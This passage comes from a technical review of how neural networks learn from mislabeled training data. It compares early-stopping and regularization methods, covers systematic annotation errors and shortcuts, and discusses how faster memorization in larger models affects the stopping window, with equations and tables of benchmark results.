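$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_i(\tilde{y}_i) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \log\big(1 - p_i \cdot t_i\big).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network gives the label a higher probability. The second falls as the network's prediction agrees more closely with its target, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. For a single example, the gradient with respect to the network's raw output for class $c$ is

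$$p_c - \tilde{y}_c + \lambda g_c, \qquad g_c = \frac{p_c}{1 - p\cdot t}\sum_k (t_k - t_c)\,p_k,$$

where $\tilde{y}_c$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others.

Suppose a clerk has labeled a 3 as an 8, and that after the early phase both $p$ and $t$ give a probability of 0.9 to 3 and 0.1 to 8. For class 3, the cross-entropy part of the gradient is 0.9, which lowers the output for 3. The penalty adds $\lambda g_3$, where $g_3 = -0.4$, so with $\lambda = 2.25$ the two parts cancel and the wrong label has no effect. For a correctly labeled 3 with the same probabilities, the gradient is −0.1 without the penalty, a ninth the size of the mislabeled image's, and −1.0 with it.

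The same cancellation also harms rare examples. If the network classified a correctly labeled 3 as an 8 early in training, the example's target favors 8 and the penalty cancels the effect of the correct label. If the network learned a wrong label early, the penalty reinforces it. The method therefore relies on the network predicting each example correctly before it starts fitting that example's label.

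The loss requires no clean labels, only the noisy training set and enough memory to store the targets, although the researchers used validation sets to choose settings such as $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, the penalty raised the test accuracy of a standard 34-layer network from 81.9% to 89.2%. On Clothing1M, which has real labeling errors, accuracy rose less, from 69.1% to 72.9%.

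### Stopping some layers sooner

Bai and colleagues suspected that wrong labels do more harm to a network's later layers, which are closer to the output, where the training signal enters. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on noisy CIFAR-10 labels for various numbers of epochs. Each time, they froze the layers up to a chosen depth and retrained the rest on clean labels. Accuracy then depended on how much the noisy labels had damaged the frozen layers. When the frozen part extended to later layers, accuracy peaked after fewer epochs of training on noisy labels and then dropped more steeply.

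Progressive early stopping gives each part of the network its own stopping time. On CIFAR-10, the method trains the whole network for 25 epochs and freezes the early layers. It then resets the remaining layers and trains them for 7 epochs, and finally resets the last layer alone and trains it for 5. With 50% symmetric errors, the two extra stages raised test accuracy from 70.8% to 75.9%, and the share of correct labels that matched the network's predictions from 75% to 81%. The baseline is the same network after the first 25 epochs, which may not have been the best point for an ordinary stop.

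The method takes only noisy labels as input, but it requires choosing three stopping times instead of one. Bai and colleagues call the extra stopping times its main limitation, though 7 epochs for the second stage worked best with every type of error they tried. The method depends on every layer learning the correct pattern before the errors, and it benefits from the gap between the two being wider in the early layers than in the later ones.

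### Stopping on some examples only

Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) introduced Prestopping in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* The method halts training and then resumes it on a "maximal safe set" of examples, whose labels match the class the network has predicted most often for them in recent epochs. It updates the set as training goes on, so a difficult example can still enter once the network has learned enough from easier ones.

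Prestopping needs either a small clean validation set or the share of wrong labels to decide when to halt. With a validation set, it halts at the lowest validation error. With the share of wrong labels, it halts when the training error has fallen to that share, which would be exactly right if the network learned every correct label before any wrong one. Song and colleagues tested the method on ANIMAL-10N, a set of photographs of easily confused animals in which about 8% of the human labels are wrong. Its test error was 0.4 to 4.6 percentage points lower than that of the other methods. This comparison uses the better of two versions of Prestopping, one of which also corrects labels, and the lowest test error that each method reached.

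Prestopping depends on a window in which the whole network can be stopped, because everything after the stop builds on the first safe set. On CIFAR-100, as on MNIST, memorization began sooner with asymmetric errors than with symmetric ones.

*Late Stopping* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2023) trains a network on the entire training set until it has memorized many of the wrong labels. For each example, the method records the first epoch by which the network has predicted the given label several times in a row. It removes the small share of examples that took longest, retrains the network from scratch on the rest, and repeats this until it has removed about as many examples as there are wrong labels. This requires an estimate of the number of wrong labels but no clean labels.

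This may seem to conflict with the poor performance of learning times on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Maini and colleagues. However, Late Stopping uses only the slow end of the ranking in each round, where learning times are much more reliable:

| Training set, 40% wrong labels | Mislabeled share of the slowest 15,000 of 45,000 | Mislabeled share of the slowest 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric errors | 96.4% | 99.9% |
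| CIFAR-10, errors that depend on the image | 78.5% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric errors | 94.6% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100, errors that depend on the image | 78.2% | 91.8% |

Late Stopping relies on a gap between the errors and the *difficult* correct examples, which is a stronger requirement than a gap between the errors and the common pattern. In the first three settings, the researchers could halve the share of wrong labels while losing at most 1.4% of the correct ones, but in the last they lost 8%. The method wrongly removed some images from rare subgroups and kept mislabeled images that looked typical of their wrong class.

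On a version of CIFAR-10 in which crowd workers mislabeled about 40% of the images, Late Stopping reached 85.2% test accuracy, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training. But it requires repeated long training, and a run on CIFAR-100 took 9.5 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for Co-teaching, an older method in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other.

Methods that choose examples by the network's early predictions still depend on timing. According to *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025), their results vary with how long the network trains before the first selection. Stopping separately on each example doesn't in itself protect against label errors either. In *Instance-Dependent Early Stopping*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025) save computation by leaving an example out of weight updates while its loss is changing at a nearly constant rate. This reduced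 the number of examples used in updates by 10% to 50% without loss of accuracy. If the labels contained errors, however, the rule could concentrate training on the mislabeled examples, since they are among the last that a network learns.

### Tests with realistic errors

Some wrong labels are easy to learn, and all four methods tend to preserve them. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave 20,000 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels that depended on the image. They sorted these images into five equal groups by how early a network learned the wrong labels, then trained new networks on 30,000 correctly labeled images plus one of the groups. The earliest-learned errors lowered test accuracy the most. One of these errors was an airplane above a large stretch of sea, labeled as a ship. In a similar set with 20% wrong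 labels, 54% of the early-learned errors were closer in the network's internal representation to the center of their wrong class than to the center of their true class, compared with 5% of the other errors.

Errors of this kind also limit the accuracy an ordinary stop can achieve. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods with ordinary training on seven sets of medical images. The ten included none of the four methods above, but the accuracy of ordinary training at its best epoch is what a perfectly timed stop would have achieved. On tissue images in nine classes with 50% symmetric errors, accuracy was 93.8% at the best epoch and 52.3% at the end. When the errors were instead modeled on a trained classifier's confusions, accuracy at the best epoch was only 76.6%.

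DivideMix uses loss to separate out suspect examples, then trains on them without their labels. It reached 92.3% at its best epoch with the same errors. Continuing to train on part of the labels can therefore recover much of the accuracy lost by stopping all training early. But Ma and colleagues found that existing methods performed substantially worse with real mistakes, so the benefit did not fully carry over.

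In *AlleNoise* (2024), Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues tested early-learning regularization, which adds a penalty to the training loss, by fine-tuning a language model to sort 502,310 product titles from the online marketplace Allegro into 5,692 categories. Sellers had listed 15% of the products in the wrong category, and experts had supplied the right ones. With the sellers' mistakes, the penalty barely changed test accuracy, which was 63.71% without it and 63.72% with it. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with 15% artificial errors, made by moving products from each category to one fixed other category, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.9% to 73.2%.

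The sellers' mistakes were largely systematic. When sellers had listed held-out products wrongly, the models came to predict the same wrong category up to 70% of the time, but they almost never reproduced the artificial errors. In many specialized categories, more than half of the products were mislabeled. For instance, sellers often listed safety shoes as ankle boots, so the model saw few correctly labeled safety shoes.

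A filtering method that skips the examples with the highest loss in each batch did worse, reaching 59.1%. Rączkowska and colleagues suggest that it discards information about small categories that the model cannot recover from the remaining examples.

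## Systematic errors that are learned as fast as the truth

Unlike random errors, mislabeled images that share a feature reinforce one another's updates, so a network can learn all of them together. Even with a small group of such errors, the window for stopping early can close almost as soon as training starts.

### A group of errors with its own direction

Take the 1,000 images of 3s and 8s again, but suppose the clerk made no random errors. Instead, a small group of 3s have nearly closed loops, and the clerk labeled every one of them as an 8. These images still look like other 3s, so the pattern "up on every 3 and down on every 8" moves their output toward the true class at speed $\lambda_s$. They also resemble one another in a way that other 3s don't, which gives the group a shared direction with its own speed $\lambda_e$. In units of the true label, the group's label is −1. The main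 pattern contributes +1, so the group's direction has to contribute −2:

$$f(t) = (1 - e^{-\lambda_s t}) - 2\,(1 - e^{-\lambda_e t}).$$

If $\lambda_e$ is exactly half of $\lambda_s$, we can write $u = e^{-\lambda_e t}$, so that $e^{-\lambda_s t} = u^2$ and

$$f = 1 - u^2 - 2(1-u) = -(1-u)^2.$$

This is never positive, and a larger $\lambda_e$ only lowers it. The network therefore never gives the true class for these images if the errors are learned at least half as fast as the main pattern. If they are learned more slowly, the output starts out positive, and the network gives the true class for a while. The table shows how long this lasts when $\lambda_s = 10$.

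| Speed of the errors, $\lambda_e$ | Highest output on the group | Time of highest output | Window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 or more | never above 0 | – | no window |

The first row corresponds to a single mislabeled image with no similar ones. The clerk would reach the third row with only about 20 consistent errors, if two images in the group are about half as similar to each other as each is to itself. About 50 such errors would remove the window. By comparison, 200 random errors in the same set left the window open until $t = 4.7$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the window stays open for 470 steps with 20% random errors and 33 steps with 2% systematic ones.

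The threshold of one half assumes that the two patterns are separate eigenvectors, which requires the group to resemble ordinary 3s somewhat less than ordinary 3s resemble one another. If the resemblance were complete, there would be no window only if the errors were learned as fast as the main pattern. For $\lambda_e = 2$, the window would then close at 0.39 instead of 0.33.

Unlike the random errors in the earlier example, these errors also affect new digits. A new 3 with nearly closed loops resembles the whole mislabeled group, so the network's output for it follows nearly the same curve, and the network classifies it as an 8.

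### Landed airplanes and whales

Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) produced this failure in real networks in *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*. Several of them had developed progressive early stopping two years earlier. The paper defines subclass-dominant noise as errors that make a wrong label the most common one within some subclass. For instance, an inexperienced annotator might label most Sphynx cats as dogs because the breed has no whiskers.

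The first experiment divided the airplanes in CIFAR-10 into landed and flying ones and relabeled every landed airplane as an automobile. This made only 2.7% of all labels wrong, but 27% of the labels on airplanes. The memorized fraction, tracked over 100 epochs of training an 18-layer network, showed that the network learned the wrong labels at the very start, so early stopping could not separate them from the correct ones. With symmetric errors, the same procedure separated the two groups well.

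For a broader test, Bai and colleagues built a dataset called CIFAR20-SDN from CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories form 20 classes of five subclasses each. In every class, they relabeled images from one subclass as the next class. Whales, for example, went from "aquatic mammals" to "fish". At an overall noise rate of 20%, every whale is labeled as a fish. The table compares this with three other kinds of error at the same rate. The first column of results gives the best test accuracy at any epoch. For the second, the researchers retrained only the final layer on correct labels after the initial training, to measure how well the penultimate layer still distinguishes the classes.

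| Training labels | Final layer, best test accuracy | Penultimate layer, with the final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| 20% symmetric errors | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| 20% errors that depend on the image | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| 20% errors that go from each class to one other class | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| 20% subclass-dominant errors | 68.5% | 81.7% |

With subclass-dominant errors, the best accuracy at any point in the run is 68.5%, almost exactly 80% of the accuracy with correct labels. We would expect this if the network did as well as usual on the four intact subclasses of each class and failed on the fifth. No stopping time, therefore, recovered much of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

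The features in the penultimate layer were much better after training on systematic errors than after training on any other kind of error. To learn that whales belong with the fish, a network needs features that recognize whales, and these are just as useful for classifying whales correctly. Only the final assignment to a class was wrong. Random errors don't teach a network such features, so systematic errors can be easier to repair, but the repair in this experiment required correct labels.

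### Training longer to find the errors

NoiseCluster, Bai and colleagues' method, uses these intact features to look for errors without clean labels. It trains the network well past the usual stopping point, then groups the images by their features in the penultimate layer. Within each labeled class, it treats the largest group as correct and every other group as suspect. Whales labeled as fish, for instance, should form a small group of their own. For each suspect group, the method averages the 20 smallest distances to images of each class and gives the whole group the label of the class with the lowest average. It then continues training on the corrected labels.

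| Wrong labels in CIFAR20-SDN | Share of the affected subclass | Ordinary training | Best competing method | NoiseCluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 60% | 70.4% | 72.6% | 80.2% |
| 16% | 80% | 67.4% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| 18% | 90% | 66.3% | 67.8% | 77.0% |
| 20% | 100% | 65.2% | 67.0% | 72.7% |

The gain is smaller in the last row, probably because no correctly labeled whales remain to show where the suspect group belongs. The method has to place the group by the whales' resemblance to seals and dolphins. In a separate comparison, all methods could also train on suspect images without their labels. With 16% wrong labels, NoiseCluster reached 80.4%, progressive early stopping 74.0%, and an extended version of early-learning regularization 71.1%, so the methods from the previous section help little against errors of this kind.

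The choice of stopping point matters less for NoiseCluster than for early stopping. It did poorly with features from epoch 20, but its results were stable between epochs 50 and 100. At epoch 200, they were still better than those of the best competing method.

The same kind of error occurs in Clothing1M, where sellers' descriptions supplied the labels. In one group of leather jackets that Bai and colleagues inspected, 313 images had a wrong label and 23 had a correct one. Selecting examples by early stopping made this worse by keeping the 313 mislabeled jackets, which agreed with the network's predictions, and discarding the 23 correctly labeled ones.

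NoiseCluster works only if the mislabeled images look different from the images that rightly carry the same label. If whales and fish end up in one cluster, the method finds nothing to correct. Bai and colleagues found that starting from a network pretrained without labels did not solve the problem. The network learned correct labels faster, but it learned the wrong ones faster too, and after a few epochs the gap between them was much smaller than when training from scratch.

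### Wrong labels from image search

The experiments on airplanes and whales use errors that researchers designed to be as systematic as possible. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies errors that arise when people collect training images from the web. The researchers searched Google Images for the classes of two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of everyday objects and animals) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Three to five workers then judged whether each image matched its label, giving about 800,000 annotations for 212,588 images. The researchers replaced from 0% to 80% of the original training images, in ten steps, with mislabeled web images. For comparison, they made training sets with the same shares of symmetric errors.

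These results are for networks pretrained on ImageNet, with the best accuracy on correctly labeled validation images followed by the accuracy at the end of training:

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Symmetric errors, best → final | Web errors, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 20% | 83.5% → 74.0% | 82.9% → 76.1% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 40% | 81.6% → 61.0% | 80.7% → 74.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 60% | 80.5% → 40.9% | 78.6% → 70.3% |
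| Stanford Cars | 20% | 81.3% → 78.2% | 86.9% → 86.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 40% | 69.3% → 56.8% | 82.2% → 81.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 60% | 47.5% → 32.8% | 73.2% → 71.4% |

The drop from best to final accuracy is the most that early stopping could save. This drop was much smaller with web errors than with symmetric ones, and on Stanford Cars it was close to zero. Jiang and colleagues conclude that early stopping may not be very effective against web errors, and that networks may not learn the real patterns first with such errors. The difference was less clear for networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet. With 20% wrong labels, web errors caused a larger drop than symmetric ones, 8.0 points compared with 5.0. Symmetric errors caused the larger drop only at higher noise levels.

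A small drop in accuracy after the best checkpoint can have two opposite causes. The errors may do little harm even when the network fits them, or the network may learn them so early that they have already lowered its accuracy by then. Stopping early gains little in either case, but an engineer can ignore the errors in the first case and needs to correct them in the second.

Both causes probably contributed here. A web search for "ladybug" returned some images of flies and other insects that belong to none of the 100 classes. A network that learns to call a fly a ladybug loses no accuracy on a validation set without flies. In Stanford Cars, by contrast, confusions often involve two car models that are both in the dataset. A Honda Civic seen from the side looks much like a Honda Accord, and a network that learns to confuse them will make mistakes on validation images too. With 40% web errors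 on Stanford Cars, the best accuracy was 8.8 points lower than with correct labels, and stopping at the best moment would have gained only 0.8 points over training to the end.

Those 8.8 points include both any harm from the errors and the effect of having 40% fewer correctly labeled images. To separate the two, the same network could be trained on the remaining correct images alone. If it did clearly better than the network trained with the errors, that network had absorbed them, whereas if it did no better, the errors were harmless. The accuracy curves that Jiang and colleagues report cannot separate these explanations, but two other measurements would help. The first is the memorized fraction over time, which rises in the first epochs if the network absorbs the errors early. The second is accuracy on held-out images with verified labels, chosen from the kinds that people tend to mislabel,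 such as side views of Civics.

### Mistakes by human annotators

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared human and artificial errors more directly in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several versions. About 18% of the labels are wrong when one worker's label is used for each image, and 9% are wrong when the majority vote is used. The "worst" version uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, so its 40% error rate exaggerates how often people err.

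To test whether the errors depended on the image, Wei and colleagues divided each class into five clusters of similar images and compared how often workers confused each cluster with every other class. The rates differed far more between clusters than would be expected by chance. They then created artificial errors with the same overall confusion rates between classes but no dependence on the image. An ordinary network did worse on the test set when trained on the human labels than when trained on the artificial ones, by 6.0 points with one worker's labels and by 9.0 points with the worst labels. The network also became confident in the human errors more readily than in the artificial ones, which Wei and colleagues attribute to workers making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

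The gap was only 1.2 points for ordinary training on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, early-learning regularization did better with human errors than with artificial ones, by 1.6 points in the worst version. The CIFAR-10 result seems to conflict with the one on Allegro's product titles, where the same penalty did not help against sellers' real mistakes. A likely explanation is that most groups of similar images in CIFAR-10N still have mostly correct labels, whereas in many of Allegro's specialized categories most products were mislabeled.

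Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, looked for the human errors that a network can learn as a pattern. They trained 1,500 networks on CIFAR-10N, each without a random part of the images under study. For every image, they could then estimate how likely a network is to predict the worker's label after training on that image, and how likely it is to do so without having seen it. If a network predicts a wrong label for an image it never trained on, it must have learned the error from other images.

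Both probabilities were above 60% for noticeably more human errors than artificial ones. Many of these human errors formed tight clusters of similar images, such as deer that workers had labeled as horses and airplanes they had labeled as ships or birds. Some of the deer may be moose, which would make even the official label doubtful. The researchers had expected human errors to need less memorization overall, but by their measure these errors needed more. Networks often failed to learn the artificial errors even when trained on them, which also produces a low memorization score. The probability for images left out of training is therefore more informative than the difference between the two probabilities.

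Lim and colleagues then created artificial errors that imitate these clusters by changing all the labels within small groups of similar CIFAR-10 images to the nearest other class. They compared these errors with those in an existing benchmark, which lie along the boundaries between classes, where images are ambiguous. With 35% wrong labels of either kind, every method they tested did 4.5 to 9.0 points worse with the clustered errors. Errors that depend on the image are therefore not all equally harmful. The result fits the finding by Yuan and colleagues that the wrong labels a network learns earliest lower its accuracy the most.

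### Shortcuts that networks learn first

Even with perfect labels, a network may first learn a shortcut, which is a feature that usually goes with the right class but does not define it, such as water in the background of a seabird photograph. Research on shortcuts is relevant to systematic errors because these also tie a label to a recurring feature. The properties that determine how quickly a network learns a shortcut should therefore also determine how quickly it learns a systematic error.

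Shah and colleagues (2020) trained networks on pairs of images in which a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either image alone was enough to classify the pair, but the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the photograph was replaced. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this experiment and finds that the networks still represent the photographs internally. Similarly, the networks trained on mislabeled whales had useful features that the final layer did not use properly.

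When a shortcut sometimes fails, networks can come to rely on the intended feature later in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks trained on a version of MNIST with colored digits learned the color quickly, and that the shape of the digit became dominant only later. Stopping early would have preserved the reliance on color. Smaller batches reduced this reliance, and random noise in the pixels increased it.

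LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for a two-layer network. The correct class depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, have the same sign, so neither input is informative alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the class in most examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network classifies almost all of them wrongly and almost all other examples correctly, even after as much training as it would have needed to learn the true rule without the shortcut. Preliminary evidence suggests that when exceptions make up a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns the true rule as well, but does not forget the shortcut.

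Longer training can therefore stop a network from relying on a shortcut, because the exceptions have correct labels that keep pushing it toward the intended feature. A systematic error has no correctly labeled exceptions. All the 3s with closed loops have the same wrong label, so further training only makes the network more confident in it.

Simplicity isn't the only thing that decides which feature comes first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for networks whose kernel stays fixed. At the start of training, the shortcut is faster if

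$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, and $\alpha$ measures how often the shortcut points to the right class. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended feature, and one that is right half of the time is never faster.

The learning-speed gap also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), images of digits contained an extra pixel that the network could use as a shortcut. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, favored the dominant feature. This protected the network from the shortcut when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated, but worked against it when the pixel was bright. Muon, a newer optimizer, learned both features at more similar speeds. This helps when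 the dominant feature is the wrong one, but it also reduces the speed difference that early stopping needs.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to state, plus an average of $D(p)$ extra bits for each of the $N$ examples that it predicts imperfectly. A more complex rule replaces a simpler one when

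$$N > \frac{L(\text{complex}) - L(\text{simple})}{D(\text{simple}) - D(\text{complex})}.$$

In the clerk's case, the rule "3s with closed loops are labeled 8" takes a fixed number of bits to describe, however many images it covers, whereas 20 random errors need 20 separate exceptions. The theory concerns dataset size rather than training length, but it implies a similar window. In tests with colored and watermarked digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks relied on simple shortcuts when data were scarce and on the digit's shape when they had somewhat more data. When data were plentiful, networks could turn to complex but unreliable cues.

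### When a systematic error leaves a window

The calculation for the clerk's 3s extends to groups in which only some labels are wrong. If a share $q$ of the group carries the same wrong label, the group's average label is $1 - 2q$ and its shared direction has to contribute only $-2q$. The output that the whole group has in common is then

$$f(t) = (1 - e^{-\lambda_s t}) - 2q\,(1 - e^{-\lambda_e t}).$$

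Whether there is a window, and how long it lasts, depends on three properties of the error.

The first is the error's share $q$ among similar inputs. If $q$ is below one half, the common output never turns wrong, so the network can fit the errors only through the slow individual directions, as if they were random. With $\lambda_s = 10$ and $\lambda_e = 2$, the window closes at about 2.0 if 40% of the group is mislabeled, 0.5 if 75% is, and 0.33 if all of it is. Bai and colleagues observed a similar threshold when they varied the share of mislabeled images in each affected subclass of CIFAR20-SDN. Early stopping worked well in all classes at low shares, but the number of memorized errors rose rapidly once more than half of a subclass was mislabeled. A high share within a group can go unnoticed in the overall error rate, which was only 2.7% in the experiment with landed airplanes.

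The second is how simple the shared feature is for the network, which sets $\lambda_e$. When $q$ is above one half, there is no window at all if

$$2q\lambda_e \ge \lambda_s.$$

The value of $\lambda_e$ increases with how prominent a feature is and how many images share it. A model can learn the same error quickly in one class and slowly in another. In CIFAR20-SDN, mislabeled images stood out in uniform classes such as trees and flowers, but were hard to tell apart from correctly labeled ones in varied classes such as insects.

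The third is consistency, or whether similar inputs receive the *same* wrong label. Suppose annotators mislabel 60% of the whales but spread the wrong labels evenly over three classes. Each wrong class gets 20% and the correct one gets 40%, so the correct label is still the most common and the network should learn it first. If annotators label all 60% as "fish", the correct label is no longer the most common.

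*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) varied how consistent the errors were in the data used to train language models from scratch. The data consisted of mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

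| Wrong solutions | Model with 86 million parameters | Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |

The preference for correct solutions was modest with random errors and disappeared with a consistent false rule. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that its frequency would predict. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. Exceptions included smaller models, which showed no preference for correct solutions on the main dataset, and one false rule of a different design, which left the correct solution ahead. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that models reject false rules more strongly the longer the rules take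 to describe, because it had come from a flawed measure. In the later experiments, the result depended on whether a model could predict the error from the problem.

An engineer can check two of the three properties without relabeling the whole training set. They can group the training inputs by similarity, verify a few dozen labels in each group, and note how many are wrong and whether they are wrong in the same way. How fast a model learns an error is harder to measure, but the test by Lim and colleagues on images left out of training comes close. Checking labels within groups is especially important when they come from a weaker model, because such a model tends to make the same mistake on similar inputs.

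## Larger models: faster memorization and less harm from it

Most of the networks described so far are tiny by current standards. A larger model may fit individual wrong labels faster, which could narrow the learning-speed gap and leave less time to stop. It may also lose less accuracy on new inputs after fitting those labels, so stopping too late would do little harm. Most experiments on model size test only one of these two possibilities.

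### Memorizing in fewer passes

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens (words and word fragments). It counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first given the preceding text. Larger models needed fewer passes to memorize 90% of the training tokens, even with the learning rate held fixed. They also memorized more before their validation performance began to worsen, and forgot less as training went on. Models that fill in blanks were a partial exception on WikiText-103, where the smaller ones memorized faster at first and fell behind only after memorizing 60% to 70% of the tokens. On a much larger dataset, the exception disappeared.

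This measure mixes memorization with knowledge of the language, because a model that knows the language well can predict some tokens in its training text without having memorized them. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, avoided this by training on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, which contain nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Some sequences appeared far more often than others. Larger models still memorized faster. The number of bits a model could store grew in proportion to its size, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, capacity is no obstacle to fitting label errors. If 20% of 60,000 digits are mislabeled, recording which ones and their wrong labels takes about 81,000 bits, which would fit in roughly 80,000 to 160,000 parameters.

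The models also became better at memorizing during training. In 12-layer models, a sequence that appeared a tenth as often needed only about a fifth as many presentations to be memorized, because the model learned it later in training. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones partway through, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation. The improvement followed the same curve at every size but continued longer in larger models.

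*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the effect of size to larger models forgetting less. Ordinary training updates and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero, both erode what a model has memorized, but this effect weakens as models grow. If large models retain wrong labels in the same way, the forgetting test that Maini and colleagues used to find mislabeled images could become less sensitive.

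### Whether the correct pattern speeds up too

Faster memorization narrows the learning-speed gap only if learning of the correct pattern does not speed up as much. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) measured both in the same models. They invented eight entities with made-up names and arranged them in a tree, with entities on the same branch sharing properties. They then mixed sentences about these entities into the continued training of two published families of language models, Pythia and OLMo 2. One entity had a property that the text never mentioned for its closest relative. A model that has learned the tree should extend this property to the relative more readily than it extends properties from other branches.

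All the 160-million- and 1-billion-parameter models they tested did so. But among Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the larger ones memorized the stated facts faster and generalized along the tree more slowly and more weakly. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model also generalized less than the 1-billion-parameter one. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a small model cannot store each fact separately fast enough, so learning the categories is easier. These results are evidence that greater size can narrow the gap. However, the training text contained no errors, the tree was very small, and models that had seen more ordinary text beforehand generalized better. The largest models usually have both more parameters and more training text, so the two effects could offset each other.

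Larger networks also fitted both right and wrong answers sooner in modular arithmetic. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden neurons on half of the 12,769 possible sums of two numbers modulo 113, with some of the answers wrong. The larger networks still fitted the wrong answers slightly before the right ones, and this gap was wider when fewer answers were wrong.

Liu and Lu attribute this lead to the small number of wrong answers, and expect it to weaken or disappear when networks train on small batches. The small number cannot be the whole explanation, however. Let $g_c$ and $g_n$ be the summed gradients of the $N_c$ right and $N_n$ wrong answers. Progress per example is then

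$$s_c = \frac{\|g_c\|^2 + g_c\cdot g_n}{N_c}, \qquad s_n = \frac{\|g_n\|^2 + g_c\cdot g_n}{N_n}.$$

The two gradients partly conflict, so $g_c\cdot g_n$ is negative. This term slows fitting more per example for the wrong answers than for the correct ones, because it is divided by the smaller count, $N_n$. The wrong answers can therefore be fitted faster per example only if $\|g_n\|^2/N_n$ is larger than $\|g_c\|^2/N_c$.

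The structure of the task probably widens the lead. Sums that share one number never have the same right answer, so learning 5 + 4 or 6 + 3 pushes the network away from the right answer to 5 + 3. The right answers therefore slow one another down. A random wrong answer is about as common among these neighboring sums as any other answer, so it isn't slowed in this way. This would also explain why the lead is wider at low noise levels, where more of the neighbors are correct.

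In ordinary addition, similar sums usually do share a first digit, and models again learn the correct pattern before they memorize the errors. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers. They gave 5% of the sums a random wrong answer and trained on batches of 2,048. After 4,000 steps, or about 200 passes through the data, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabeled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorize the wrong digits only after step 5,000. Narrower models could not memorize all the errors, even with twice as many layers.

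Pretrained language models can have a stopping window too. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on noisy labels for names in text. BERT went through phases of fitting, settling and memorization.

In theory, the gap can widen with size, as it does in the two-layer networks that Montanari and Urbani analyzed. This requires small initial weights in the output layer. With large weights, the network starts in a state that already allows complex functions, and training loses its bias toward simple ones.

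Larger models therefore memorize faster in nearly every experiment, but the effect of size on the gap depends on the task and setup. None of these studies measured how the length of the stopping window changes with size in large language models trained on wrong labels.

### When overfitting stops being harmless

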